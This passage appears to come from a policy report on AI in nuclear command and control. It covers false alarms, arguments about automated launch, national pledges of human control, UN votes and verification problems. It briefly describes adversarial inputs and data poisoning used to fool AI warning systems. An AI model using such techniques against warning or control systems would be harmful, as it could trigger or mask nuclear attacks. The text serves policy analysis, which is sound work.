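Official judgments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater say that “in no way” was the United States close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order a response. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the alarms had nearly caused an international crisis, and GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come “uncomfortably close to premature reactions”. Both judgments can be right,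 because sending up aircraft too early is a premature reaction but is still many steps away from a missile launch.

### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

How far anyone should trust a warning depends on how often the system gives false alarms compared with how often anyone attacks. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

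*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of attack is one in a million per day, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm a year. Over a million days, there would be about one real attack and 2,740 false alarms, so only about 0.04 percent of alarms would be real.

If two sensors fail independently, requiring both to give an alarm on the same day would reduce false alarms to about one in 365 years. But if a tenth of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, a false double alarm would occur about every ten years, and most of the benefit would disappear. The last column repeats the calculation for a severe crisis, in which the chance of attack is one in a thousand per day.

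| Condition for an alarm | Alarm is real, normal day | Alarm is real, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two independent sensors | 12% | 99% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms with a shared cause | 0.35% | 78% |

A single fault that causes false warnings across several sensors is a realistic worry. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars worked, but the computers and communications equipment behind them had faults, so adding another sensor would not have helped. An AI program that combined all the sensor data into one assessment could create the same problem.

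One false alarm a year is also a fair assumption for that period. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences that officers called in the 18 months to June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four incidents between October 1979 and June 1980 escalated to a threat assessment conference. These were the November and June alarms, a falling rocket body that a radar mistook for a missile, and a Soviet training launch of four missiles. NORAD then improved its equipment and procedures, but GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

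On a normal day, almost all alarms would be false even if the system were better at detecting real attacks. Reducing false alarms would make each alarm much more likely to be real, but for an alarm from one sensor to be as likely real as false, the system would have to average about 2,800 years between false alarms. AI might reduce the false alarm rate substantially, but nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching the system operate.

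The crisis column shows the limit of this argument. When war is close, an alarm may well be real, and the result depends heavily on *p*. Satellites and radar can't measure *p*, so a person has to estimate it from politics and history. Petrov did roughly that when he asked himself how the United States would start a war.

The argument also applies to people who launch on warning, since a president who acts on a false alarm makes the same mistake as a program that does. In a 1979 memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019), William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, objected to a plan for launching missiles while under attack because the warning systems were “just not good enough”. The low chance that a surprise alarm is real is a strong reason to wait for better evidence, but it supports human control only if people are better than machines at waiting, or at recognizing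 when a warning makes no sense.

### Reasons that better AI could weaken

Critics of automated launch often point to the lack of data. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so no warning system has ever been tested against one. Messmer argues that a system trained on data from other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear crisis, because a nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, and because peacetime data differ from crisis data.

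The shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. Countries test missiles regularly, and US satellites compare the heat they detect with that of earlier Soviet launches, so software that recognizes a launch has real examples to learn from. Working out what a launch means is harder. When the Soviet Union fired four training missiles in March 1980, American sensors correctly detected them, but one appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States, and officers still had to decide whether it was an attack.

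A more capable AI might need fewer examples, because it could draw on history, diplomacy and intelligence as a human analyst does. Developers could also train it on simulated attacks, though a simulation is built on its designers' beliefs about how a war would begin. Better AI could weaken this objection but not remove it, because even if the system were reliable, its owners would have no set of real nuclear attacks to test it on.

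Automated systems have also failed in conditions their designers had not expected. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In 2007 a software fault disabled the navigation and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues call this kind of automation "brittle" because it works well in predictable settings and badly outside them. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to operate without human control in high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations. In 2025 Shanahan still described large language models as too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis.

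Those judgments were about the AI of the time, and they become less convincing as newer systems handle unfamiliar situations better. Shanahan himself expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security tasks. But no set of tests can include every surprise, and some of the old failures seem obvious only in hindsight. Shanahan adds that small errors may spread when AI models use one another's outputs, and that no simulation can fully reproduce a nuclear command system in a real crisis. A model that passes every test by itself might still fail as part of that system.

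An adversary might also deceive or hack an automated system. Horowitz and colleagues describe false inputs that cause a neural network to misidentify something with high confidence, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker alters the training data so the system learns the wrong thing. An intruder could also exploit the errors that any large program contains.

A third state or a terrorist group might want to trick a nuclear state into launching, to start a war between two other countries. The nuclear state's adversary would seem to have less reason to try this, because it would be the likely target. An attacker might also want the system to miss a real strike. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980, when they asked whether officers who had coped with stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

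Better AI could strengthen the defense, but attackers will have better AI too, so progress alone doesn't determine who wins. People can be deceived too, and Shanahan expects adversaries to try this with fabricated audio and video of political leaders. But a program, unlike a person, can be copied. An attacker who steals a copy can try thousands of inputs in private until one fools it, and can expect the same input to fool the original.

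### Reasons that better AI would leave in place

A nuclear launch is irreversible. When a false display in 1980 led the Strategic Air Command to order its crews to start their engines, it could then order them to shut the engines down. Hart and Goldwater defended the first order as prudent because it protected the bombers without committing anyone to an attack. Time reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had told President Carter in a memorandum that misleading computer warnings would recur but that there was no chance of “irretrievable actions” based on them. Nobody could give that assurance about a system with the power to launch missiles.

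Irreversibility raises the standard of proof for an automatic launch system, but it doesn't by itself show that a person should decide. If a machine made far fewer mistakes than people, and everyone could be sure of it, irreversibility would be a reason to let the machine decide. But developers could not release an automatic launch system, see where it fails and correct it, as they can with most software, because its first serious failure might be a nuclear war.

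Two automated systems could also trigger each other. Suppose a false warning leads country A's system to put its bombers and missiles on alert. Country B's sensors detect the activity, and B's system raises the alert level of its own forces. A's sensors then detect B's preparations, which look like confirmation of the original warning. Both systems may be working as designed. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the second alarm is not independent of the first, though it may appear to be.

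After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might start a "chain reaction". A defense official could not rule it out and hoped that the Soviet system had equally good safeguards. Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter after the 1979 alarm that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Horowitz and colleagues call the problem “tight coupling”, in which one action quickly triggers another, leaving little time or opportunity for anyone to step in. Human decisions restore some delay. Better AI on one side would not solve the problem, because the danger comes from how the two systems interact, and neither side can test its software against the other's secret software. Faster AI could make the problem worse. The best remedies are probably agreements and direct communication between the two governments, and rules that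 make both systems wait.

Another reason is the need for an accountable person. Shanahan says that the decision to launch must remain “a distinctly human responsibility” and that machines cannot replicate moral judgment. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. Using nuclear weapons may kill millions of people, and on this view a person with legitimate authority must make that choice and answer for it.

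Accountability might mean little after a nuclear war, when there might be no court or electorate left. Supporters of automation can also argue that the president who approved the options and switched the system on is accountable for the result. But that president would be answering for a general policy, perhaps years old, and not for the decision to act on a particular warning.

Accountability can also encourage the wrong decision. Investigators questioned Petrov's conduct after the false alarm, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system the military had rushed into service. An officer who expects to be blamed for ignoring the computer has a reason to follow it. The argument from accountability is most convincing for the leader who makes the final choice and can weigh the deaths on both sides and refuse. It is weaker for a junior officer whose superiors mainly want to know whether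 he followed the procedure.

### People make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can reply that human judgment is a poor safeguard. Petrov was unsure and partly guessed. In *From the Shadows*, his 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, came close to waking the president. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He changed his mind because of sensor data, after Odom rang again, a minute before the planned call to Carter, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980.

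In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) makes the most detailed case against relying on a human in the loop. He reconstructs the alarm of June 3 minute by minute. The first false reading appeared at 2:25 a.m., and three minutes later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. By 2:40 NORAD had assessed the information as false. Yet at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon escalated the discussion to a threat assessment conference, and two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began.

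Hart and Goldwater say that the officer convened the conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous and sees no good reason why the officers did not stop much sooner. On June 6, when they knew the system was producing errors, the Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended. He concludes that people followed checklists that assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any moment. The officers in 1980 could at least compare the odd numbers with the raw sensor data. Podvig thinks a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI would be harder to question, because the people at NORAD might not know how the program produced it.

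This evidence weakens the idea that any human in the loop is enough, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better. The officers were slow to end the alarm, but they concluded within minutes that it was false and took only reversible steps. A launch program connected to the faulty display would have received a report of 200 incoming missiles. Better-designed software would have checked the display against the sensors, as the officers did, but only if its designers had anticipated that failure. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two sources only after the alarms.

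Leaders may fail in worse ways than duty officers. In remarks to a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026, Kimball said that the world already depends on a handful of people who might behave irrationally (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A machine could not stop such a leader from ordering a launch unless it could veto the order, which almost nobody proposes. Automatic launch would therefore add another way for a nuclear war to start without removing the risk that an irrational leader starts one.

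The disagreement is about whether a machine's judgment could be so much better than a person's that it would justify giving up the chance to stop a launch. Nobody can measure how either would perform in a real nuclear attack, so the comparison has to rest on indirect evidence. Without better evidence, not launching is still the safer default, at least for a state whose forces can survive a first strike.

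### How wide is the agreement?

Few polls have asked experts whether they reject automated launch, so the claim that most do rests mainly on what specialists and officials have written and said. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey about AI and national security in which 33 percent of respondents expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it. This result reflects worry about AI in general and does not show how many respondents would object to automatic launch.

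Better evidence comes from people who want more AI in nuclear forces, since they have the least reason to exaggerate its dangers. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the US government, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI “has to be throughout” the nuclear command system and would greatly help early warning, but that pressing the button must stay with the president. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests in the same conversation that AI could give a president more time and better information. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Cox and Williams (2021) and Horowitz and colleagues (2019) for the argument that AI can make nuclear crises more stable, for example by improving warning and so giving leaders time to consider a response, a benefit that assumes a leader still makes the decision.

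Experts who agree that a human must decide to launch nuclear weapons may mean every launch, or only the one that begins the war. McGuire insists that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects people to delegate later decisions, and he thinks AI might make some of them once a nuclear war has begun. Vaddi asks whether a president who had approved an overall plan would need to approve each strike by every system with some autonomy.

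Critics of AI in nuclear forces agree that a human must make any launch decision, but they want further safeguards. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) describes a July 2026 appeal from Rome in which Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts urged governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to it. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already “integral” to the command's mission.

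There is some agreement outside Western countries as well. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that retired military experts in India advocate human oversight, and that in 2024 China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2025 white paper, China returned to broader wording about human control of “relevant weapon systems”, which does not mention nuclear weapons specifically.

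The consensus may also be easy to join because it requires so little of leaders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand such a decision to a machine, so Joe Biden and Xi Jinping gave up nothing by promising not to. This is probably true of most leaders in normal times, but it is too strong as a general rule, because Soviet planners considered an automatic trigger before rejecting it, and Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American version in 2019. Horowitz and colleagues expect the temptation to automate launch to be strongest in states that doubt their forces or command system would survive a first strike. Those states would give up the most by keeping the promise in a crisis.

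## What nuclear-armed states have promised, and what their wording leaves out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements, which differ in the steps they cover and in what a person would have to do at each step.

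### How the pledges came about

The American pledge came from a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission urged key states to affirm that “only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons”. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. McGuire, who had worked with the commission, suggested such a pledge at the White House in mid-2021. He told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He said the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials had more important things to argue about.

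Britain published first, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which promised “human political control of our nuclear weapons” at all times, whatever use Britain made of AI. In August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to that year's NPT review conference, and the US review came out in October. Vaddi recalls a different order, with the American sentence coming first among the five recognized nuclear powers and Britain and France following later in the year. Officials may have drafted the texts in that order.

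The joint paper presents human control as long-standing policy and, as Shanahan points out, does not mention AI. That omission makes the promise broader in one respect, because the promise applies to any kind of automation. Perimeter relied on sensors and simple logic, so a pledge limited to AI might not have covered it.

### Deciding, informing and executing

A pledge can cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, the steps that inform it (such as detecting an attack, assessing it and preparing options) or the steps that carry it out (such as authenticating the order, transmitting it and firing the weapons). The table lists the main texts by date and, in the last column, whether a government could claim to comply with a human only on the loop.

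| Text | Steps it covers | Human role it requires | Could a veto be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | “Critical” actions that inform or execute the decision | “Control and involvement” | Possibly |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use | “In the loop” | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | “Control” | Possibly |
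| US defense act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | Execution of the president's decisions | “Positive human actions” | No |
| Pakistan's submission to the UN on military AI | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | “Meaningful human control” | Possibly |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | “Relevant weapons systems” in general | “Ultimate responsibility” and “control” | Possibly |
| India's statement, February 2026 | “Decisions regarding nuclear weapons” | “Control” | Possibly |
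| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | “In the loop” | No |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | “The field of nuclear weapons” | A “decisive role” | Possibly |

The joint paper of 2022 covers the steps before and after the decision, but only those that are "critical", and the nuclear powers have not agreed on which those are. A government might decide that sorting satellite data is not critical, because officers assess the results afterwards. But if the software discards a genuine signal, no one further up the chain will see it. The paper also implies, without stating, that a person makes the decision itself. It refers to "sovereign decisions" without naming who makes them, while the US texts name the president.

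The American wording has changed slightly since 2022. That year's Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for “all actions critical to” informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference kept the human in the loop “in all cases” but left out the reference to critical actions. The new version could be read as stricter, since it no longer exempts actions that are not critical, or as looser, since a single person somewhere in the process might now satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of existing policy, which is probably how its drafters meant it.

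Taken literally, both US versions would be hard to keep. If a human had to be in the loop for informing the president, no warning data could move up the chain until somebody approved them. The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 put their data straight onto the screens at several command posts, and approving every reading first would use up minutes that the president might need. The government more likely means that people must assess a warning before the president acts on it. That rule is sensible, but it allows much more automation than the wording suggests.

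The American pledge applies "in all cases", with no exception for strikes after the first one. McGuire thinks a president might let AI make some of the later decisions, which would break the pledge as written.

The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only “the decision to use nuclear weapons”. A government could comply with it while software detected the attack, recommended a response and carried out the order, as long as a leader approved the response first. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States had pressed China for a couple of years to get this sentence. He calls it much simpler than the American pledge and would not call it an agreement, since the two governments only put the same sentence into their separate summaries of a meeting. He still counts that as a success, and McGuire adds that China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy.

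China's own white paper of November 2025 is vaguer. It calls for people to take “ultimate responsibility” and for human control of “all relevant weapons systems”, to prevent unauthorized actions. It doesn't single out nuclear weapons or any step in a launch. A commander who takes responsibility for the result of an automated strike would arguably meet the call for “ultimate responsibility” without having approved the strike.

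Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that “decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control”. The plural “decisions” might cover dispersing weapons or raising their alert level as well as firing them, which would make the statement broader than the Biden–Xi sentence. It still does not mention the information Indian leaders would act on or how their orders would be transmitted.

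In its submission to the UN, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to “meaningful human control” over decisions to use nuclear weapons, said it supported the principle, and urged all “nuclear-weapon states” to endorse it. Under the NPT, that term covers only the five recognized powers, so the statement is more an appeal to others than a promise about Pakistan's own forces. But Pakistan also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the 2022 formula about informing and executing. On paper, its position is therefore broader than India's or China's, although endorsing a summit document commits it to less than a statement of national doctrine would.

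In Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for “positive human actions” to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The requirement applies to the crews and officers who execute an order, not to the information that reaches the president. Congress also assumed that the president would make the decision but did not require it.

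### When a veto counts as control

"Control" is the most common term in these texts, and it can mean either approving an action or being able to stop it. Suppose a state builds a system that launches on warning unless its leader cancels within four minutes. The leader has some control over the outcome, so the government could claim to be honoring the Biden–Xi statement. Most people would find that claim dishonest, but the statement's wording does not exclude such a system. All the texts do exclude a system that starts a nuclear war on its own with no person able to intervene.

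The two US formulas are firmer because, under either one, the covered steps do not go ahead if the person does nothing. A human in the loop must approve the action, and silence does not count as a “positive human action.”

None of these texts specifies when a person must make the decision. Lowther and McGiffin argue that their automatic mode leaves the decision with the president, because the president has chosen the responses in advance. If a government accepted that argument, an automatic system could fit within the Biden–Xi statement. It might also fit within Section 1638 if missile crews still had to turn their keys when the software sent the order. The US promise of a human in the loop for *informing* the decision is the best protection against this reading, because in automatic mode the software would assess the attack without anyone approving its assessment.

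Broader commitments tend to require less. The Russian text covers the whole field of nuclear weapons but requires only that human judgment be decisive in some way, whereas Section 1638 sets a firm requirement for one stage. The US pledges are worded broadly and firmly, but the US government decides for itself what they mean in practice.

### Russia's objection to “meaningful human control”

In a comment on a December 2024 UN resolution about military AI, Russia accepted human control over weapons that use AI as “an important constraint” and held that a human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting several common terms into international agreements, including “meaningful human control”, “context-appropriate human control and judgement” and “forms and degree of human involvement”. It also rejected technical standards including predictability and explainability.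 Its reason was that none of these has a clear definition in international law.

Russia is right that "meaningful human control" lacks an agreed definition. Two governments could sign a promise to maintain it with quite different systems in mind, and each could then accuse the other of breaking the promise. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same problem.

The objection is a reason to agree on definitions, but Russia has shown little interest in doing so. The Arms Control Association describes Russia's approach to regulating military AI as generally unilateral. Russia's own wording is no more exact. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promised that human involvement and judgment play “a decisive role”, with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. That promise would not require Russia to change Perimeter. Leaders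 activate the system and, according to the most likely account, officers complete the launch, so Russia could call the human role decisive. It could probably say the same of a fully automatic version that leaders had to switch on first.

The dispute also limits what nuclear-armed states could agree to in a common text. Pakistan has urged others to endorse "meaningful human control", but Russia wants to keep that phrase out of agreements. The states would probably all accept nothing stronger than "human control" without an adjective, which is also the wording that rules out the least.

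### A clause that disappeared

The United States left its stronger wording out of the published *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of good practices that other governments could endorse. The State Department led work on the declaration. Shanahan reports that the original draft asked governments to maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, in almost the same words as the 2022 joint paper. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan does not explain why the clause was removed, but takes the removal as evidence that the international consensus exists in principle but not yet in practice.

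The American pledge still stood after the removal, and the government has since repeated it. Removing the clause let countries endorse the declaration without taking any position on nuclear weapons. The clause reappeared in the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by India, or by America's two main nuclear rivals, Russia and China.

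### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it would control them would come close to an admission. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about its command system.

North Korea has come closer to promising the opposite of human control. In September 2022 its parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces but also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would launch it under standing orders. Standing orders would resemble American pre-delegation and keep people in the loop. In either case, North Korea is using the threat of automatic retaliation to deter an attack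 on its leader, and a pledge of human control might weaken that threat.

### Nuclear powers vote against human control

In 2025 Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles security questions, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *First Committee Monitor*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

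Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a resolution on human control of nuclear weapons. They included the three that had jointly promised such control in 2022. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, as must India and Pakistan if RSIS is counting all nine.

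The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands “human control and oversight” of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated the weapons. This is wider than most national pledges because it covers whole systems, not only the decision to fire. It is also weaker in one respect, because a person can oversee a machine without approving what it does. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ensuring that such systems “will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons”. It asked them to carry out those policies and to report on them voluntarily, without prejudice to national security.

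The vote doesn't show that the opponents want automatic launch. France and Britain voted against the resolution even though its preamble quotes their own pledge. They did not oppose or abstain on a broader resolution about military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, so they probably objected to the nuclear text in particular. That text describes total elimination as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war, and it would invite other states to examine systems that nuclear powers keep secret. A government that intends to keep its nuclear weapons, and to keep people in charge of them, could have voted no for either reason.

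The United States opposed both resolutions, although it had voted for a similar text on military AI in 2024. The US delegation explained the change by saying that the broader resolution could lead to a global regime of “centralized control over a critical technology” (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This is an objection to international regulation of AI, so it would apply to almost any UN text on the subject, however close to existing American policy.

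General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even when they use the word “demands”. The Assembly did, however, put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, and RSIS thinks the resolution created an important platform for continuing talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more reserved. It describes the resolution as a cautious step that will be limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

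On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about new technology in early warning, command and communications, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so none of the almost 150 countries that attended in some capacity had a nuclear command system to which the appeal could apply.

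### Talks and legislation since the pledges

The nuclear powers have done little to turn their statements into common rules. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, limits or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. The Biden–Xi statement had not led to a process for American and Chinese officials to work out what it required.

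In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe the record since 2024 as “modest progress”. They had called for a Chinese commitment in an earlier article, and they regard Xi's as a valuable first step with much work left to do. They think nuclear AI is a low priority for the Pentagon for now, because it is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. That could make restraint easier to negotiate, since the government would give up little that it urgently wants. The low priority also means that few senior officials have a reason to spend time on the subject.

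Section 1638 only states a policy on what AI "should not" do, and American legislation could go further. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 is firmer and would bar AI from the decision to launch, whereas Section 1638 covers the people who execute the order. Together they would require a person at both steps, but neither would guarantee to the president that people had checked the warning.

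### Why nobody can check

Governments usually verify arms control by counting things. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, dealt with missiles, bombers and warheads, which inspectors can visit and satellites can often see. It expired in early 2026, as Kimball notes. Even in force, it could not have verified a promise of human control, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order to fire it.

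The difference between a system with a human in the loop and one without may be a setting in a command computer. An inspector who found Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system in manual mode would not know whether it would still be in that mode the next day. The inspector could ask to examine the software, but the owner could install a different version afterwards.

States also have a good reason to refuse such an inspection even if they are keeping their word. Knowing exactly how a nuclear command system authenticates and transmits orders would reassure an adversary, but it would also show the adversary where to attack the system. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that putting the shared statements into practice would require understanding how each country is integrating AI into its armed forces, which he called a well-kept secret.

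Spying might fill some of the gap, but the Soviet Perimeter system is a discouraging example. US intelligence took its 1984 rehearsal for an ordinary test, and even former Soviet officials later disagreed about whether the system needed a human decision. An adversary could hardly expect to learn more about a system that is still in service.

Vague wording also makes breaches harder to identify. Even with complete access, an inspector looking for a breach of the 2022 joint paper would need to know which actions are critical and how much human involvement is enough. The firmer texts are easier to apply because an inspector could look for a path by which an order could reach the missiles without a person acting, although failing to find one would not prove that none existed.

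A government may not be able to tell whether it is keeping its own promise. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems can influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing it is there. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without such a rule, a president could promise in good faith to keep people in control of the steps that inform a decision, and wrongly believe the promise was being kept.

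Since nobody can verify a pledge, it matters how much an observer can learn from the pledge alone. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain state is secretly building an automatic launch system. Suppose also that 95 percent of states without such a plan would make a pledge if asked, and that 80 percent of states with one would do so too, because lying carries little risk. The observer's estimate should then fall to about 8.6 percent if the state makes the pledge and rise to about 31 percent if it refuses.

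A pledge that almost any state would make is weak evidence of restraint. A refusal tells an observer more, but only if states that intend to keep humans in control rarely refuse. Israel has a separate reason for silence, and France and Britain evidently had other reasons to vote against the UN resolution, so an observer should read less into those cases than the calculation suggests.

### What an unverifiable promise can still do

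The best argument for the pledges is that they influence the governments that make them. When McGuire proposed the American pledge in 2021, defense officials thought the subject strange. Within a few years, Congress had written a version of it into law, and an administration with a very different attitude to AI regulation had repeated it at an NPT conference. A later official who wanted an automatic launch system would have to argue against a published policy. That would not stop a determined president, but most such proposals would come from people below the president who need money and approval.

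Pledges can also encourage other pledges. Pakistan cited other states' commitments when it endorsed the principle. The UN resolution quotes the American, Chinese, British and French statements and urges other states to make similar ones. India's statement also came later, although the timing alone doesn't show that the earlier pledges caused it.

The value of these promises as reassurance is more doubtful. Shanahan thinks that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, because it might lead a state to speed up its own systems. A public promise may ease that fear a little, but it can't do much if the worried state has studied the wording and knows how much it permits.

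The promises are probably most useful against the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested, which works only if a leader announces it. A state that had promised human control would have to break its promise in public, which would give its allies and neutral countries a clear reason to condemn it. Verification matters much less here, because the state's own announcement would be the evidence. A secret system like Perimeter is much harder to restrain this way.

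Critics worry that the pledges give the false impression that governments have dealt with the problem. Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but says it overshadows the harder issue of false confidence in the information leaders receive. He considers automated launch authority relatively easy to prohibit because its dangers are well understood. The history of the wording supports him, since China and the United States agreed that a person should make the final decision but did not extend that agreement to the warnings and advice that person would rely on.

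## Human supervision of automated nuclear functions: where experts disagree

Experts mostly agree that a person should make the final decision to launch. They disagree about how much of the earlier warning, planning and communication a machine should handle, and about whether a person should approve each result or only watch for mistakes.

### The 2025 debate over AI in US nuclear command

In January 2025 two specialists debated whether the United States should rely more on AI for decision-making in its NC3 systems (CSIS transcript, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who has also worked for the defense company Anduril, spoke in favor. Paul Scharre, who once led the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons policy, spoke against. Neither wanted AI to decide on a launch. According to Breaking Defense's news report *ChatNC3*, they disagreed about whether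 algorithms should help with a much earlier step, processing intelligence about a possible attack.

Mineiro thought AI suitable for almost all of NC3. The one exception she named was automated weapons release “with humans not on the loop”. She also said that AI should not automate the authority to release weapons, so she evidently didn't mean to permit a system that launches by itself while a person watches, although her exception, taken literally, would permit one. Later she spoke of “a human on the loop making that decision”, but by the usual definitions a person who makes the decision is in the loop.

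Reports of what US officers want show the same looseness. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) paraphrases a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers as saying that humans must always be "in or at least on the loop", but the officers' quoted words are stricter. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, said "we have to have a human in the loop". Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always decide whether to use the weapons. The paraphrase would be alarming if it described launch authority, but it fits some of the supporting tasks the officers wanted AI to do.

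### What a machine might do while a person watches

The table lists eight functions and assumes that a machine performs each one by itself unless a supervisor stops it.

| Function | Default action | Can anyone undo it? | How a rival might read it | Evidence of use or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | The alert goes up the chain | Yes, but leaders may already have reacted | It probably can't see the alert, only the reaction | Long automated; some AI in use |
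| Raise alert levels or disperse forces | Bombers and mobile missiles get ready or move | Yes, but not instantly | As preparation for a first strike | No automatic system publicly known |
| Reroute messages | The message takes the path the software picks | The route, yes; a missile launch that follows, no | It probably can't see the change | Automated networks since the Cold War; US interest in AI |
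| Retarget missiles | The missile receives a new target | Yes, until launch | It probably can't see the change | Rapid retargeting reported in US and Russian forces |
| Prepare strike options | The options reach the leader, but no strike follows | Yes, until the leader gives an order | It can't see the options and may assume the worst | US decision-support tools in development |
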